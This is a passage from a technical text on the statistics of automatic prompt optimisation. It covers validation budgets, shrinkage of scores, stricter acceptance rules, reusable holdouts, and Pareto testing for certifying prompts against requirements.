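*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) separates the search for prompts from their full validation. Its program keeps a new prompt if it beats its parent on a small group of training questions, and the new prompt can then become a parent without a full validation. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the program freezes it and runs 20 of them on the whole validation set. Across five benchmarks and two models, at least one of the method's two versions came first in seven of ten comparisons, helped by having two entries against GEPA's one. GEPA used 30 full validations.

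One version chose the 20 prompts almost entirely at random, and the other used a small neural network that predicted scores and favoured unfamiliar prompts. Neither was consistently better. If random choice does as well, the 80 unvalidated prompts can't have contributed much as candidates. They probably helped as starting points for later revisions, since the search built longer chains of revisions than GEPA in nine of the ten comparisons. Comparing 20 prompts rather than 100 also reduces inflation, by about a quarter if the prompts are equally good.

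Validation on a few dozen items may do little to help choose a prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of updating a prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One adopted every rewrite unchecked. The other generated three rewrites, scored them on 50 validation items and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt. In the main experiments, on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, validation did not significantly improve scores on the test items. But with five validated runs per setting, each significance test had only an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect. Validation did help significantly in further runs on the logic puzzles, where a second model graded the answers from 0 to 100. This evidence is too weak to recommend skipping validation, but it is consistent with a standard error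 of about 7 percentage points on 50 items.

A team can use the same budget better by concentrating it on close rivals. Suppose it has sixteen prompts and 1,600 evaluations. An equal split gives each prompt 100 items. Sequential halving, the elimination schedule described earlier, divides the evaluations into four rounds of 400. Each prompt gets 25 items in the first round, then the best eight get 50 more, the best four 100 more and the last two 200 more. Each finalist is therefore tested on 375 items, and the standard error of its score is 2.4 points instead of 4.6. However, the first cut relies on only 25 items per prompt and may remove the best one. The winner's score is also still inflated.

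### Shrinking scores towards the mean

Another remedy pulls each score towards the average of all candidates. If $\bar\mu$ is that average, $\sigma_\mu$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and $e_k$ is the standard error of candidate $k$, the corrected score that Berman and colleagues use is

$$\tilde\mu_k = \alpha_k\,\hat\mu_k + (1-\alpha_k)\,\bar\mu, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + e_k^2}.$$

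When all the standard errors are equal, every score shrinks by the same factor and the candidates stay in the same order. Shrinking therefore changes the reported score but not which candidate is chosen. It also leaves every false member on the Pareto front, because dominance depends only on the order of the candidates on each metric.

Shrinking scores toward the average can improve the choice when some candidates have answered more items than others, as in MO-CAPO or sequential halving. Suppose the average accuracy is 0.70 and true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. One prompt scores 0.82 on 30 items and another scores 0.78 on 300. Their standard errors are about 8.4 and 2.6 points, so their shrunken scores are 0.72 and 0.76, and the prompt tested on more items is selected.

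In Hu and Tang's loops, shrinking removed most of the average bias, as the table above shows, but particular settings remained biased. With 16 items and greedy acceptance, the corrected gains ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high. On TREC, shrinking removed part of a large real gain. On Banking77 and GSM8K it removed too little, because an error that shifts all of a round's measured gains equally does not change the differences between candidates.

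### Why stricter acceptance did not help

A loop could also require more evidence before replacing the current prompt. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance, which takes the best rewrite if it scores any higher than the current prompt, with three stricter rules. The first applies McNemar's test to the items on which the two prompts' results differ, and accepts the rewrite if it wins more of them than would be likely by chance. "Select-then-confirm" picks the best rewrite on one half of the validation items and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. The "pilot gate" uses an earlier run to estimate how often rewrites help, and accepts a rewrite if its estimated true gain is positive after shrinkage.

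The table gives the real gain over the starting prompt with 16 validation items, averaged over eight seeds.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Pilot gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Averaged over all 32 pairs of runs, the pilot gate ended 2.1 points behind and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, and neither difference was significant. The study could reliably detect only improvements of about 3 points or more for the pilot gate, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

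The result is surprising because the same kinds of rule help with single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed individual rounds and drew new items for each decision, the average greedy decision with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The pilot gate did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted rewrites in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful.

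Whole runs differ from these replays in several ways. A prompt that scored well by luck is hard to beat on the same items, and this lock-in may already make a loop cautious, which leaves less harm for a stricter acceptance rule to prevent. A stricter rule can also block the first few rewrites of a one-sentence prompt, which bring much of the gain on TREC. Across the 32 runs with 16 items, McNemar's test accepted three rewrites, while greedy acceptance accepted 69. On Banking77, where few rewrites help, accepting no rewrites worked about as well as any other rule.

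Each rule also has weaknesses. Select-then-confirm has only eight items for selecting a rewrite and eight for confirming it. The pilot gate depends on its pilot, which was a single run on GSM8K, where the gate did significantly worse than greedy acceptance. The error rate of McNemar's test holds for one fixed rewrite tested on new items, but the loop tests the best of four rewrites on items it has already used.

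Confirmation doesn't make the validation score accurate either. With select-then-confirm and 16 items, the final score was still 10 to 18 points too high. The loop reuses the confirming half every round, so that half is no longer an independent check.

### Limiting what the search can learn

Two methods from 2015 make it safer to reuse a holdout set by restricting feedback. One is the reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. When an analyst asks for a model's score, a program compares the score on the training data with the score on a hidden holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training score, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The analyst can request a very large number of scores as long as few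 of them reveal overfitting.

The Ladder, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, does something similar for competition leaderboards. It reports a new best score, rounded, only if a submission beats the old one by a set margin. With a margin of 0.05 and a best score of 0.70, a submission that scores 0.73 leaves the leaderboard at 0.70, and one that scores 0.76 moves it to 0.75. Someone who makes tiny changes therefore can't see which ones happened to raise the score and keep them.

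Both methods limit the number of paths a search can take, as the bounds on adaptive reuse require. They are designed to keep the reported number from being inflated, and any benefit to the choice is indirect. They would be hard to use on the small validation sets common in prompt search, because a margin wide enough to hide the noise on 100 items would also hide most of the real improvements.

### Certifying the members of a front

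A team with firm requirements can test whether the members of a Pareto front meet them. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a method called Pareto testing, which uses one split of the data to find the front and another to certify its members.

Suppose a search has produced prompts A to D of the running example and a fifth front member, F, with a validation accuracy of 0.85 and a diversity of 0.35. The team requires an accuracy of at least 0.60 and a diversity of at least 0.30, and scores all five prompts on $n = 500$ new items. For each prompt and requirement, it computes a p-value, which limits how likely such a good result would be if the prompt really missed the requirement. If the measured score clears the requirement by $g$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

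$$p = e^{-2ng^2},$$

and if the score falls short, $p = 1$. A prompt has to meet both requirements, so its overall p-value is the larger of the two.

| Prompt | New accuracy, diversity | p for accuracy | p for diversity | Overall p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.20 | below 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0.82, 0.36 | below 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.69, 0.45 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
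| C | 0.70, 0.70 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| D | 0.58, 0.80 | 1 | below 0.0001 | 1 |

If the team tested each prompt at the 5% level, the chance of certifying at least one bad prompt could reach 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of prompts, so each prompt must reach $p \le 0.01$. B and C pass, and F fails. The team doesn't need to divide again for the two metrics, because a prompt that misses either requirement can be certified only if it passes the test for that requirement.

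Pareto testing avoids the division by testing the prompts in an order fixed on the first split. On the validation scores, B clears its tighter requirement by 0.15, C by 0.10 and F by 0.05, while D only just meets its tighter requirement and A misses one. The team tests them in that order at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. B, C and F pass, then D fails, which ends the procedure. The overall error stays at 5% because a bad prompt can be certified only if the first bad prompt in the sequence passes its test. The order matters because the team would have certified nothing if A had come first.

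Testing only the candidates on the Pareto front also helps. If the team had applied the Bonferroni correction to all 200 candidates in the search, each would have needed $p \le 0.00025$, and B would have failed as well.

With at least 95% probability, every certified prompt meets both requirements, so the team can choose any of them, even after seeing the new scores. The guarantee covers only the requirements. B's 0.69 is still an estimate, and B may not belong on the front, since C beats it on both metrics on these items.

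The test has to cover every requirement. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a simulated mobile network with delay limits for two classes of user. Settings certified for only one class broke the other class's limit in 83% or 87% of 100 runs, depending on which class was tested. Pareto testing controlled both delays.

They also describe an experiment with 100 prompts for classifying film reviews, which aimed to find the shortest prompt with an error rate of at most 20%. It used 1,000 reviews to find the front and another 1,000 to certify its members. An extended version of Pareto testing, which also used GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of which prompts would be more reliable, found shorter certified prompts than the ordinary version. However, it guaranteed only that, on average, at most 10% of the certified prompts would miss the requirement. A team that ships the shortest certified prompt can't assume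 that its risk of missing the requirement is at most 10%, because the prompts that miss it may well be the short ones.

### What to state with a front

Most teams that publish a front have no single requirement to certify, and their readers will have different preferences. A paper that plots one should state:

- how many items each split contains and what the search used them for, including the source of any worked examples and whether related items could fall into different splits;
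- how many candidates the search scored, including those it rejected, because inflation depends on the number tried and not on the number plotted;
- how many times the whole search ran with different random seeds, with a separate front for each run;
- an interval for every noisy metric, calculated over items, because several answers to the same item are not independent evidence;
- the test scores of every member chosen on validation data, next to the validation scores, including members that turn out to be dominated.

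Readers need the full list of test scores, including those of dominated members, to compute the approximation gap or noisy R2, or to apply their own threshold.

The intervals should allow for the number of points on the plot. With 500 test items, an accuracy of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about ±4 points on its own. For a front of five prompts with two noisy metrics, that interval has to widen to about ±5.8 points for all ten intervals to hold at once with 95% probability. A claim of a trade-off between two neighbouring prompts on the front should also include an interval for the difference between them on each metric, measured on the same items. That interval is often narrower, because item difficulty affects both prompts.
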